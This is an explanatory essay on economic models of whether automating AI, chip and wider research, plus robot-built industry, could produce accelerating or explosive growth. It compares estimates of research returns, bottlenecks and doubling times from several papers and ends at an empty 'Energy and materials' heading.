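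An AI that caught more design errors might shorten the average chip project more than one that wrote circuits quickly, even if it checked designs slowly. Checking a design often accounts for over half of its cost, according to Krishna and colleagues, because a bug in a finished chip can mean making new masks, which cost more than $30 million for the most advanced processes. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first attempt, and 75% ran late.

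### The returns to chip research

Even with long delays, the chip technology loop could sustain itself if each round brought a large enough improvement. The historical record is encouraging, although people usually cite it as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that maintaining the usual growth in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density grew so much faster than research effort that r is still high.

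In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. To measure research effort, they add up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divide the total by the income of college-educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5.

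The answer changes with the spending they count, but it stays well above 1. The last column divides 35% by each growth rate.

| Research counted | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the share that companies' patents link to semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| All research by chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
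| Intel alone, semiconductor share | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel row is the least informative, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and grew partly by overtaking its rivals.

These figures may overstate what chip researchers achieved by themselves, because chipmakers also benefited from advances in materials, optics and software that other industries paid for. Bloom and colleagues can ignore such spillovers because they make research look more productive, which works against the decline in productivity they set out to show. But ignoring them makes estimates of r too high. If outside research had supplied half of the improvement, r would be about 2.6. Bloom and colleagues also assume that Moore's law never slowed, so any recent slowdown would mean a lower r today. On the other hand, missing data on early research spending could make effort seem to grow too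 fast, which would make r look too low.

A more serious problem is that transistor counts rose largely because each new process made transistors smaller, which took new machines and often new factories. The research figures leave out the cost of building those factories. An r of 5 therefore reflects research plus continual construction, and may be much too high for design work on a fixed set of machines. Estimates of r for software have a similar weakness, because compute was growing too.

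Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also starts from an r of about 5, using calculations per dollar instead of transistor counts. It then makes these adjustments:

- It lowers r to 3, because human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs to hardware research and AI would not supply the laboratories and equipment.
- It doubles r to 6, because better chips also let developers train more capable AI.
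- It lowers r to 4, because later improvements will be harder to find, and then somewhat further because experts think current technology is approaching its limits.

Forethought estimates a very roughly 65% chance that this loop alone would produce accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The first adjustment may be too small because it treats extra thinking as a fairly good replacement for extra equipment. If researchers need test wafers that spend months in a factory, physical experiments could limit chip research just as experiment compute could limit software research.

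However, the chip loop can matter even if its r is below 1. If the same AI workforce improves both software and chips, their r values add together. Each 1% increase in research labor eventually raises software efficiency and chip quality by their respective r values, in percent, and both gains feed back into research labor. If r for software is 0.5, progress accelerates as long as r for chips is above 0.5, a tenth of its historical value. Forethought gives the combination about a 75% chance of accelerating progress. The chip loop's contribution would come later, though, because new chips take time to produce.

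### How far chips can improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude, measured in calculations per joule. The estimate rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That permits 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 3 million times today's figure of about 10^13.

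The estimate is a theoretical ceiling, and it does not show that anyone could build a chip that reaches it. Reversible computing, in which a chip erases less information, could in principle exceed that ceiling. Energy per calculation is also an imperfect measure of progress, because AI developers are currently short of finished chips. Making chips more cheaply would give them more compute even if each calculation used the same energy.

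Today's chip technology has much less room to improve. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that its energy efficiency could improve by another 50 to 1,000 times, and Forethought uses a figure of 200. The gains are limited partly because transistors cannot keep shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that the shrinking will stop by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers, a few atoms across.

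Compute per watt has recently improved by 43% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years. Automated research could shorten this, but producing the chips would still take time. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, and its designers rely on compute from the previous one. A 200-fold gain would then require seven or eight generations. If each took four months to manufacture and four to deploy, the total would be about five years, even if design took no time. Overlapping the generations would save some of that time.

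If r for software is 0.5, the multiplier from the previous section turns a 200-fold gain in compute into a 40,000-fold gain in research labor in the long run. That could transform research without any new factories, if existing ones could make the improved chips. But some of the 200-fold gain probably depends on smaller transistors, which would require new lithography machines. Getting much closer to Landauer's limit would require an entirely different kind of chip, and somebody would have to build the equipment to make it.

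## If only research is automated, does the wider economy take off?

Automated research makes the wider economy richer only when its discoveries change what farms, factories and hospitals produce. Higher output can then pay for more chips and more research, which creates a loop through the whole economy. Whether this loop speeds up while people still do the production work depends on the value of r for technology in general, which estimates put much lower than for software or chips.

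### When people still do all the production

Trammell and Korinek study this case with a deliberately simple model. Output is proportional to A × L, where A is the level of technology across the economy and L is the number of people. A better tractor or accounting program lets each worker produce more, but production still needs the worker. Capital (machines, buildings and chips) grows in proportion to output, because people invest part of what they produce. As long as people do the research, technology follows the usual equation:

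growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

When AI takes over research, capital K replaces people as the research input. Since K is proportional to A × L,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × K^λ ∝ A^(λ−β) × L^λ

With a constant population, growth therefore speeds up only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r is above 1. The software loop has to meet the same condition, but here each gain in technology must raise economic output before it supplies more researchers. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) reach an equivalent result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They write the yearly flow of new ideas as K × A^φ, which is the equation above with λ = 1 and β = 1 − φ, and find that incomes become infinite in finite time if φ is above zero.

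Economy-wide evidence suggests that r is well below the threshold. Trammell and Korinek use an r of about 1/3, from the same research by Bloom and colleagues that implies an r of 5 for chips. If λ is 0.6, then β is 1.8, and each doubling of technology takes 2.3 times as long as the one before. Automated research would keep making discoveries, but at a falling rate unless the population grew.

A growing population can sustain steady growth, because more workers produce more capital for research. The reasoning used earlier for growing compute gives the long-run rates:

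- If people do the research, A grows at r times the rate of population growth, or one third of it.
- If capital does the research, A grows at r/(1 − r) times the rate of population growth, or half of it.

With population growth of 1% a year, automating all research would raise the long-run growth of output per person from 0.33% to 0.5%. Both figures are below the 2% growth of recent history, when the number of researchers grew much faster than the population.

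Growth could boom before it settles to its long-run rate. Information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American output, so an economy could multiply its research effort many times before it ran short of people to build chips. Suppose technology had been improving by 2% a year, automation makes research effort 100 times as large overnight, and the population stays constant. With λ at 0.6 and r at 1/3, technology would improve by about 31% in the first year. The rate would fall to about 6.6% a year after a decade. After three decades, it would be about 2.6%, and technology would be about eight times as advanced as at the start, compared with 1.8 times if it had kept improving by 2% a year.

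That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that firms adopt every discovery immediately and that research requires only AI labor. Still, even if automated research can't sustain its own growth, it could produce a century of ordinary progress in a few decades. Trammell and Korinek add that the boom might not end, because it could lead to machines that also do production work.

### Would r be higher for automated research?

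The figure of 1/3 comes from research done by people. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might do better. One, as noted earlier, is that λ could be higher, because a developer can use extra resources to build larger systems instead of adding separate researchers.

β might also be lower. In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, researchers make progress by combining existing ideas, and good combinations become harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only a few ideas at once. A large AI model could consider more. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a person must learn before contributing anything new. But they also warn that if the best ideas are simply running out, a better researcher faces the same shortage.

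One of these effects is that research has drawn in less talented people as it has expanded, so part of the apparent decline in returns comes from a decline in the average researcher's talent. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Trammell and Korinek cite, estimate that r would be about 3/5 without this effect. AI would avoid the problem, because a developer can copy the best system. An r of 3/5 would still be too low for acceleration, but at that value automating research would raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth.

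The high values of r for software and chips are more promising, because these two technologies determine how many AI researchers the economy can run. Improving them could multiply research effort repeatedly, even without faster growth elsewhere. A model with a single kind of technology may therefore fail to predict an explosion that begins in one or two fields.

### Research may need a growing economy to learn from

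Trammell and Korinek also describe a limit that could undo much of this advantage. Some progress comes from learning by doing, which means finding out what works by producing things and watching the results. Engineers learn from machines that break down, for example, and doctors learn from patients who respond unexpectedly to a treatment. If research needs this kind of information and nothing else can replace it, even a huge number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually have too little to study.

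If information from the economy becomes the bottleneck, the research input would grow with the economy instead of with effective compute. Suppose r for software is 1.5, which is enough for a self-sustaining loop if AI labor is the only input. If the economy grows by 3% a year, software efficiency would eventually improve by only 4.5% a year under this bottleneck. That is still faster than the economy, but better software would no longer increase the input that limits further research.

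Recent AI progress gives this argument some support. Developers trained their models on the vast amount of text already on the internet, and further large gains may require collecting what people learn at work. AI has matched or exceeded people most readily in programming, language and strategic games, where data is plentiful or developers can generate more. That pattern also suggests the limit varies by field. An AI system can test a program thousands of times in a data center, but a trial of a new hip replacement has to follow patients for years.

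The limit would weaken if AI could learn from fewer examples. Trammell and Korinek suppose that AI needs about 10,000 times as much data as people to learn a comparable skill, and cite evidence that the data AI needs has roughly halved every year. At that pace AI would catch up in about 13 years, and automated research might make this happen sooner. But getting more out of existing information would not reveal how an untested material behaves.

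In other models, the rate of progress is limited even when information is plentiful. If many experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers raises the growth rate only up to some maximum. Existing data cannot easily rule this out, because an r of 1/3 is compatible with both exponents being very low. Better AI might raise the maximum by speeding up each step, but nobody has measured by how much.

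Private research also has to be profitable. A firm profits from an invention until somebody invents something better, so very rapid innovation gives it less time to recover its costs. Aghion and colleagues model a case in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people must do the second. As the first step speeds up, the reward for the second falls, and in the extreme case innovation stops. Governments could fund the human step, or AI could take it over, so this is a weaker limit than a lack of information or time.

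### Several kinds of research in one economy

NBER Working Paper 35155, by Davidson and colleagues, extends the analysis to an economy with several technologies that improve at different rates. Korinek is an author of both papers. The newer model has four activities: software research, hardware research, research into all other technology, and the production of goods and services. AI does a share of the tasks in each activity, and people do the rest.

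AI labor depends on the efficiency of software, the calculations that each dollar of chips provides, and the number of dollars that the economy invests. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Here fS is the share of software research tasks that AI does, fH is its share of hardware research, fA is its share of other research, and fY is its share of production. Simple accounting gives the intuition for the weights. Suppose that AI labor grows by 1%, and allow enough time for the effects to work through:

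- Software efficiency rises by fS%, because r for software is about 1 in this calibration. The same compute then supplies more AI labor.
- Chip performance per dollar rises by 5fH%, because r for chips is about 5. The same investment then buys more compute.
- Other technology improves enough to raise output by 0.53fA%. Part of the extra output pays for more compute.
- AI's work in production raises output by a further fY%, which also pays for more compute.

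If these effects add up to more than 1%, each round of growth in AI labor leads to a larger one. Davidson and colleagues call the software and hardware effects the technological feedback loop, and the effects that pass through output the economic feedback loop.

The weight of 0.53 fits the low economy-wide r discussed above. Better technology raises output directly and also leads people to build more ordinary machines, which raises output again. A related condition in Trammell and Korinek gives a weight of 0.5 when capital earns a third of income and r is 1/3. Automating all research outside software and hardware would therefore fall well short of the threshold.

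The table shows what share of tasks AI must take over in the activities listed, assuming the share is the same in each activity and zero elsewhere.

| What AI helps to do | Condition | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f > 1 | about 100% |
| Hardware research | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f > 1 | 17% |
| Software research and production | 2f > 1 | 50% |
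| All four activities | 7.53f > 1 | 13% |

In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks in each of the other activities. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.33. Software research contributes 1, enough on its own to reach the threshold, and the small amounts of automation elsewhere push the total past it.

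The simulation assumes that investment rises with output, so the owners of a growing economy keep putting money into compute. It leaves out the time needed to train models, manufacture chips and build data centers. The result also depends on r for software. If the weight on software were 0.6 instead of 1, the sum would be about 0.93, and the loop would only amplify growth from elsewhere. As earlier sections showed, current estimates cannot reliably distinguish these values.

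### AI labor can explode before output does

The weighted sum can cross the threshold without the whole economy taking off. Suppose AI does 25% of hardware research and nothing else. The weighted sum is 1.25, so in the accounting above, chips keep improving at an accelerating rate. But fA and fY are both zero, so neither research into other technology nor production uses the extra AI labor. Farms, building firms and hospitals would therefore grow no faster than before.

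The 5% shares in the simulation provide only a weak connection to the rest of the economy. When AI labor grows by 1%, output eventually rises by 5% of 1.53%, or a little under 0.08%, so doubling output would take roughly an 8,600-fold increase in AI labor. An accelerating loop can supply such an increase on paper, because the equations set no limit on how much AI labor it can produce.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and Forethought's figures for chips range from 200-fold with current technology to about a million-fold in theory. By the same accounting, output would grow about fivefold in total at the low end of both ranges and roughly 65-fold at the high end. At 2% annual growth, these gains would take about 80 and 210 years, respectively.

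These conversions are rough because they hold AI's share of the other activities at 5% and assume that progress continues to the limits. Even the smaller gain would transform the economy if it arrived within a decade, but it would still be finite, and growth could fade long before the economy reached it.

### What the hardware threshold proves

The 20% threshold for hardware research follows almost entirely from the assumed r of 5, since 1 divided by 5 is 20%. At that threshold, AI would need to do only a fifth of the research while people continued to make all the chips, so automated factories appear unnecessary. But if outside industries supplied half of the past improvement in chips, r would be 2.5 and the threshold would be 40%.

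The larger issue is that the model lets research substitute for chip production without limit. Every dollar invested buys more and more calculations, so a factory that keeps making a million chips a year could supply ten times the compute, then a thousand times, then a billion times. The loop can therefore continue without automated factories, because each chip keeps getting more powerful.

If AI did only hardware research and current chip technology could improve another 200-fold, AI labor could grow about 200-fold on the same investment. That would change research dramatically, but any further growth in AI labor would require more investment or better software. More automation would make AI labor reach this limit sooner but would not raise the limit.

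The threshold also depends on r staying at 5 without the construction that accompanied past progress. If the next improvement needs a new factory, money is not enough, because builders, machine makers and technicians have to do the work.

Delays also rule out the literal singularity. In an earlier estimate, each new chip would take eight months to manufacture and deploy, even if designing it took no time. Six years would therefore allow nine successive generations. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than three years to reach volume production, so two such factories built in sequence would take more than six. Growth could still be very fast, but each round could start only once the hardware from the last was ready.

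Without further improvement in chips, the hardware term drops out. AI would then need to do about 40% of the tasks in every activity for growth to accelerate, instead of 13%. If software also reached its limit, the condition would be

0.53fA + fY > 1

Even with all research automated, AI would have to do at least 47% of production for the wider economy to take off. Trammell and Korinek's condition gives a similar answer. With r at 1/3 and capital's share of income at a third today, machines would have to take over about half of what workers now do in production. The two results are not independent, because the models share an author and use much the same economy-wide estimate. But they show that improvements in software and chips only postpone the need to automate production.

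### When the slowest tasks set the pace

All the thresholds so far assume that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that AI cannot do cap output, just as a fixed supply of experiments could cap software research. Economists often call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

The ceiling can be low. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, AI does 20% of hardware research tasks at unlimited speed, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining 80%. Research becomes at most 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as fast. The hardware loop would get a modest, one-time speedup and then stop accelerating. Under the same assumptions, unlimited AI labor on 5% of production tasks would raise output by only about 11%, instead of the fivefold gain or more in the earlier calculation.

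Aghion and colleagues connect this problem to Baumol's cost disease. Goods become cheap and take up a shrinking share of spending where productivity rises quickly, so growth comes to depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Computing speed has risen about 100 billion-fold since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved much less, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of a heat source's energy an engine can turn into work.

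This objection applies even to superintelligent AI. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, and suppose that AI becomes unboundedly good at the cognitive ones. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output is modest. For a large effect, AI would have to discover much better ways to do physical work, and nature may limit how far some of that work can improve. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

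AI will affect some research fields more than others. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that its effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In software research, AI could perform a large share of the tasks productively and face few bottlenecks, while cancer research still waited for clinical trials. This supports treating fields separately, as Davidson and colleagues do, but makes their assumption of easy substitution less likely to hold in every field.

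### How much weak links slow growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the effect. They first suppose that software becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by only about 2%. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy, and making all of it infinitely productive raises output by less than 20% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

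The calculation behind these figures treats workers who no longer do cognitive tasks as idle. If they all moved to physical work and were equally good at it, the gain would rise to about 48%. The calculation also holds technology fixed, so it leaves out whatever an unlimited supply of researchers would discover.

Their full model does include research. Automation produces new ideas, the ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data since 1950 and run it forward under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve:

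| | Machines improve as in private business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the growth of machine and human productivity at a task | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | about 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| If no essential task permanently needs people | Much faster growth, but only after many decades | Infinite income before 2060 |

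In the first case, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, the economy follows almost the same path whether machines eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them. Eventually, growth explodes with full automation but falls to about 0.5% a year if people must keep doing that 3%. Economic data from the early decades would therefore be of little use in predicting which outcome will follow.

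The historical estimates behind this model are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each period, a method they call heroic. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The model is also of little use for studying the automation of research alone. In it, ideas are made from the same goods that people consume and invest, so research becomes automated exactly as fast as everything else. AI companies are trying to automate research much sooner than the rest of the economy. A sudden, very large increase in research labor could speed up the later automation of production in a way the model does not represent.

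### How quickly automation must spread

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but argue that these do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. With bottlenecks, automating a fixed share of tasks, such as 5% or 20%, is no longer enough. AI's share must keep rising and approach 100%, so that the remaining human work never holds back the rest for long.

The bottleneck models themselves support the logic of this reply. Aghion and colleagues show that steady automation of the remaining tasks can sustain growth, because a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over 5% of the remaining research tasks each year, effective research effort grows by about 10% a year without new researchers. With r at 1/3, technology then improves by about 3.3% a year. Growth accelerates only if the fraction of remaining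 tasks automated each year rises.

In Jones and Tonetti's framework, with their elasticity of 0.3, output per person grows about 1.4 times as fast as the share of tasks across the economy that need people shrinks, leaving aside other sources of growth. That share has recently been shrinking by about 1.7% a year, and in the computer-industry scenario it starts out shrinking by 4% a year. To reach growth of 30% a year, the threshold Davidson used in 2021, the share would have to shrink by about 18% a year, or halve roughly every four years.

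Forecasters disagree mainly about whether such a jump is plausible. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the fastest scenario in another version of Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. In the calculation above, 13% growth requires the human share to shrink by about 9% a year, five times the recent rate, and 30% growth requires it to shrink at about eleven times the recent rate.

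Automated research could raise that rate by inventing better robots and cheaper ways to use them. But a robot can't take over a task until somebody has built it and put it to work. If people do all the building, the spread of automation depends on how many machines they can produce each year, however good the designs become.

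## How fast could growth be if machines built the chips, power plants and factories?

If machines also do the building, every machine can help make more machines. The stock of machines, including chips and power plants, can then grow without more workers or new ideas.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek start with the simplest case, in which a machine can do any job a person can do. Here they use A for the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If society invests a share s of its output in new machines, and a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, then

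growth rate of the machine stock = s × A − d

Suppose A is 1, society invests half its output, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year and doubles every 1.7 years. Investing all output would shorten the doubling time to about nine months, and investing a fifth would lengthen it to about seven years.

This formula does not include r, the returns to research, so the stock grows whenever s × A exceeds d, however hard new ideas are to find. Research still speeds up growth by raising A. If A rose to 2 in the example, the growth rate would rise from 40% to 90%, and if A kept rising, growth would keep accelerating.

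Trammell and Korinek point out that rapid growth needs self-replicating machines only in the industries that make capital goods. If robots could build power plants but not care for children, the stock of power plants and chips could still multiply, though childcare might hold back living standards.

Because land and other natural resources do not multiply, growth in Trammell and Korinek's model eventually stops if there is no new technology. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income today, and a share that small slows growth very gradually. If the share stayed at 5%, growth in the example would fall from 40% to about 25% a year once the machine stock had grown a thousandfold, and would stop only once it had grown roughly 100 trillion-fold. This assumes that machines can always substitute for scarce land to the same degree. Growth would stop much sooner if some resource had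 no substitute.

### An estimate from industrial accounts

Hundreds of industries supply one another, and no real machine builds copies of itself, so the value of A depends on all of these industries. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output about once a year.

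An economy with only two industries shows how the method works. To make one machine a year, a machine shop needs one machine and a quarter of a unit of power. A power plant needs four machines for each unit of power it supplies. Each machine of yearly output therefore requires two machines, one in the shop and one in the plant. An economy that splits 100 machines evenly between the two makes 50 a year. If ten wear out in that year, the stock grows by 40%.

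Growth depends on how the machines are split. With 80 in power plants and 20 in shops, the same economy would make only 20 machines a year and leave most of its power unused. It could reach its fastest growth rate only after sending enough new machines to the shops.

Binder's four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this for about 400 industries:

1. Government tables show what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output.
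2. Other tables show how much equipment and building space each industry holds and how fast these wear out. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power utilities.
3. Robots and data centers replace the workers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces about four full-time manual workers, and a $425,000 server does the thinking of about 130 workers.
4. People consume nothing, and the calculation finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest while all of them grow at the same rate.

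In that mix, the output of every good exactly covers three uses:

output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

The maximum growth rate is the largest g that satisfies this equation for all goods at once. (It is an eigenvalue of the matrices that describe the industries.) The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

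| What the calculation includes | Plants keep current hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
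| Some output goes to consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

The growth rate depends most on how much output is reinvested. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. The mix of industries would also have to change, with machinery rising from about 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

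In Binder's calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 if plants run day and night. He writes that this would not affect the growth rate significantly, but his figures suggest a larger effect. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards. The choice of country matters less. A coarser version of the calculation, with free labor, gives doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years for 16 rich countries.

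The estimate is probably too low because it is based on the methods of 2017, which firms chose when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and other things only human staff need, allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back older methods that used more labor and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947 could be a better model for a robot economy than a modern mill. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though Binder considers several of them uncertain.

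### The first doubling would be the slowest

Like the badly split economy in the example, today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machines that make machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore simulates a planner who shifts investment toward heavy industry without letting consumption fall below its current level.

In the simulation, machinery and metal production double within months, but the output of utilities, mostly electricity, takes much longer. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Tearing down existing buildings for parts saves at most a few months. The simulation starts with machines that can do every job, so these times exclude the years needed to develop them.

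These figures suggest that automated production would not speed up the growth of compute much at first. New compute already grows faster than Binder's economy, but only while chips take a rising share of spending. Once that share stopped rising, an economy that doubled every year would raise the growth of new compute from about 1.5-fold to threefold a year, and one that doubled every two years would raise it to about 2.1-fold. Automated industry would matter mainly because it could sustain roughly today's pace for much longer.

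### AI directing human builders

Growth could speed up before robots can do the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages: people doing physical work under AI direction, fully automated robot factories, and nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar present it as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

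In the first stage, workers might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, so that an AI could watch the job and give advice as they worked. AI could also redesign a factory's processes and coordinate thousands of people on a building site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold, within a few years, by multiplying three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
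- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead of top firms over the average.
- Twice as many people do manual work, because AI has taken over office jobs.

The second gain looks too large. Top firms may be ahead partly because they employ the best workers, an advantage already included in the first gain. Better equipment and locations, which AI advice does not supply, also help. Binder cites data showing that a factory near the top of its industry produces about 50% more than the average factory from the same inputs. Binder also cites research suggesting that management, technology and education explain only about a third of such differences. If better organization raised output by 15% instead of tripling it, the total gain would be less than fivefold.

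Additional workers also need equipment. This may be a smaller problem on building sites, where crews work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so second and third shifts could use the same cranes and excavators. A chip factory that already runs day and night has no idle hours for extra shifts to fill.

Construction times already vary widely, which is the best evidence for this stage. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days with human workers, while most factories take one to two years. If AI planning made ordinary projects nearly as fast as the best ones, many factories could open in less than half the time, even without robots. Chip factories would probably gain less because they need long periods of testing and specialized machines that can take more than a year to arrive.

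A tenfold gain would be large but would happen only once. If it applied fully to chips, it would equal about two and a half years of growth in compute sales at the recent pace. With r at 0.5 for software, it would eventually raise AI research labor about a hundredfold. After that, growth would again depend on the number of workers, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can do physical work.

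### Robot factories, then smaller machines

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Production can sustain its own growth once a whole network of factories can reproduce itself, even if no single robot can. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year with current physical technology, and supports this with two calculations.

One estimate compares the value American manufacturing adds each year with the value of its buildings and equipment. The ratio is about one half, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI could manage the equipment better. The approach is a cruder form of Binder's method, so the agreement between the two estimates is not independent confirmation.

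The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 of work a year would need five months. But a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, since the factory normally lasts for many years. A robot population that doubled every few months would have to build new factories just as fast. For this reason, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers.

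They are less specific about the real world, where they expect the first doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. Studies of other industries suggest that costs halve after one to five doublings of production. Suppose the first three doublings of the number of robots take a year each, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Nine doublings would then take a little over five years and multiply the number of robots by 512.

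The third stage would use very small machines, because small things are faster to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time. These animals show that physics allows fairly complex organisms to replicate fast, but they are much weaker evidence that fast replicators could also make computer chips, which need precise materials and long supply chains.

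### A model in which growth pays for compute

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) treats automation across the whole economy as a gradual process. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and it has three connected parts:

- Investment buys chips and research. Better hardware improves only new chips, while better software improves every chip already in use. Costs rise when the economy tries to add compute too quickly.
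- Compute automates work. Training larger models lets AI do more kinds of task, and running more copies supplies more "digital workers" for those tasks.
- Human and digital workers produce output with capital and natural resources. A planner then divides the output between consumption and further investment, with the aim of making people as well off as possible over time.

Automation raises output, which pays for more compute, which automates more tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% a year requires AI to do about 50–70% of them. The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, but this slows growth less than they expected.

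As in the other models with bottlenecks, such growth lasts only while automation keeps spreading to new tasks. Unlimited AI labor on 30% of tasks would raise the effective labor supply only about 2.5-fold, but in GATE further investment keeps making more tasks possible to automate.

The model's default settings also give some implausible results. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They added three obstacles to the model: investors who doubt how far automation can go, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, but it exceeds 30% only around full automation.

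In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. They object that the GATE model's curve linking compute to automation has little justification, and that the model uses the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, even trimming hedges and driving a bus. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, adds that AI will change how people and machines complement each other, while the model keeps that relationship fixed. He also disputes that AI labor accumulates. He thinks chips and algorithms accumulate, while companies switch digital workers on and off as needed.

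Other critics think the model is too cautious. Greenblatt, another reviewer, argues that it effectively ignores AI that is faster or better than people and does not properly address whether such AI could speed up building chip factories.

GATE's most serious gap for physical production is that it has no robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace human labor in every task. In GATE, enough compute can therefore lay bricks and install pipes. The model is useful for studying how automation could pay for its own expansion, but it leaves out the difficulty of automating construction.

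### Energy and materials

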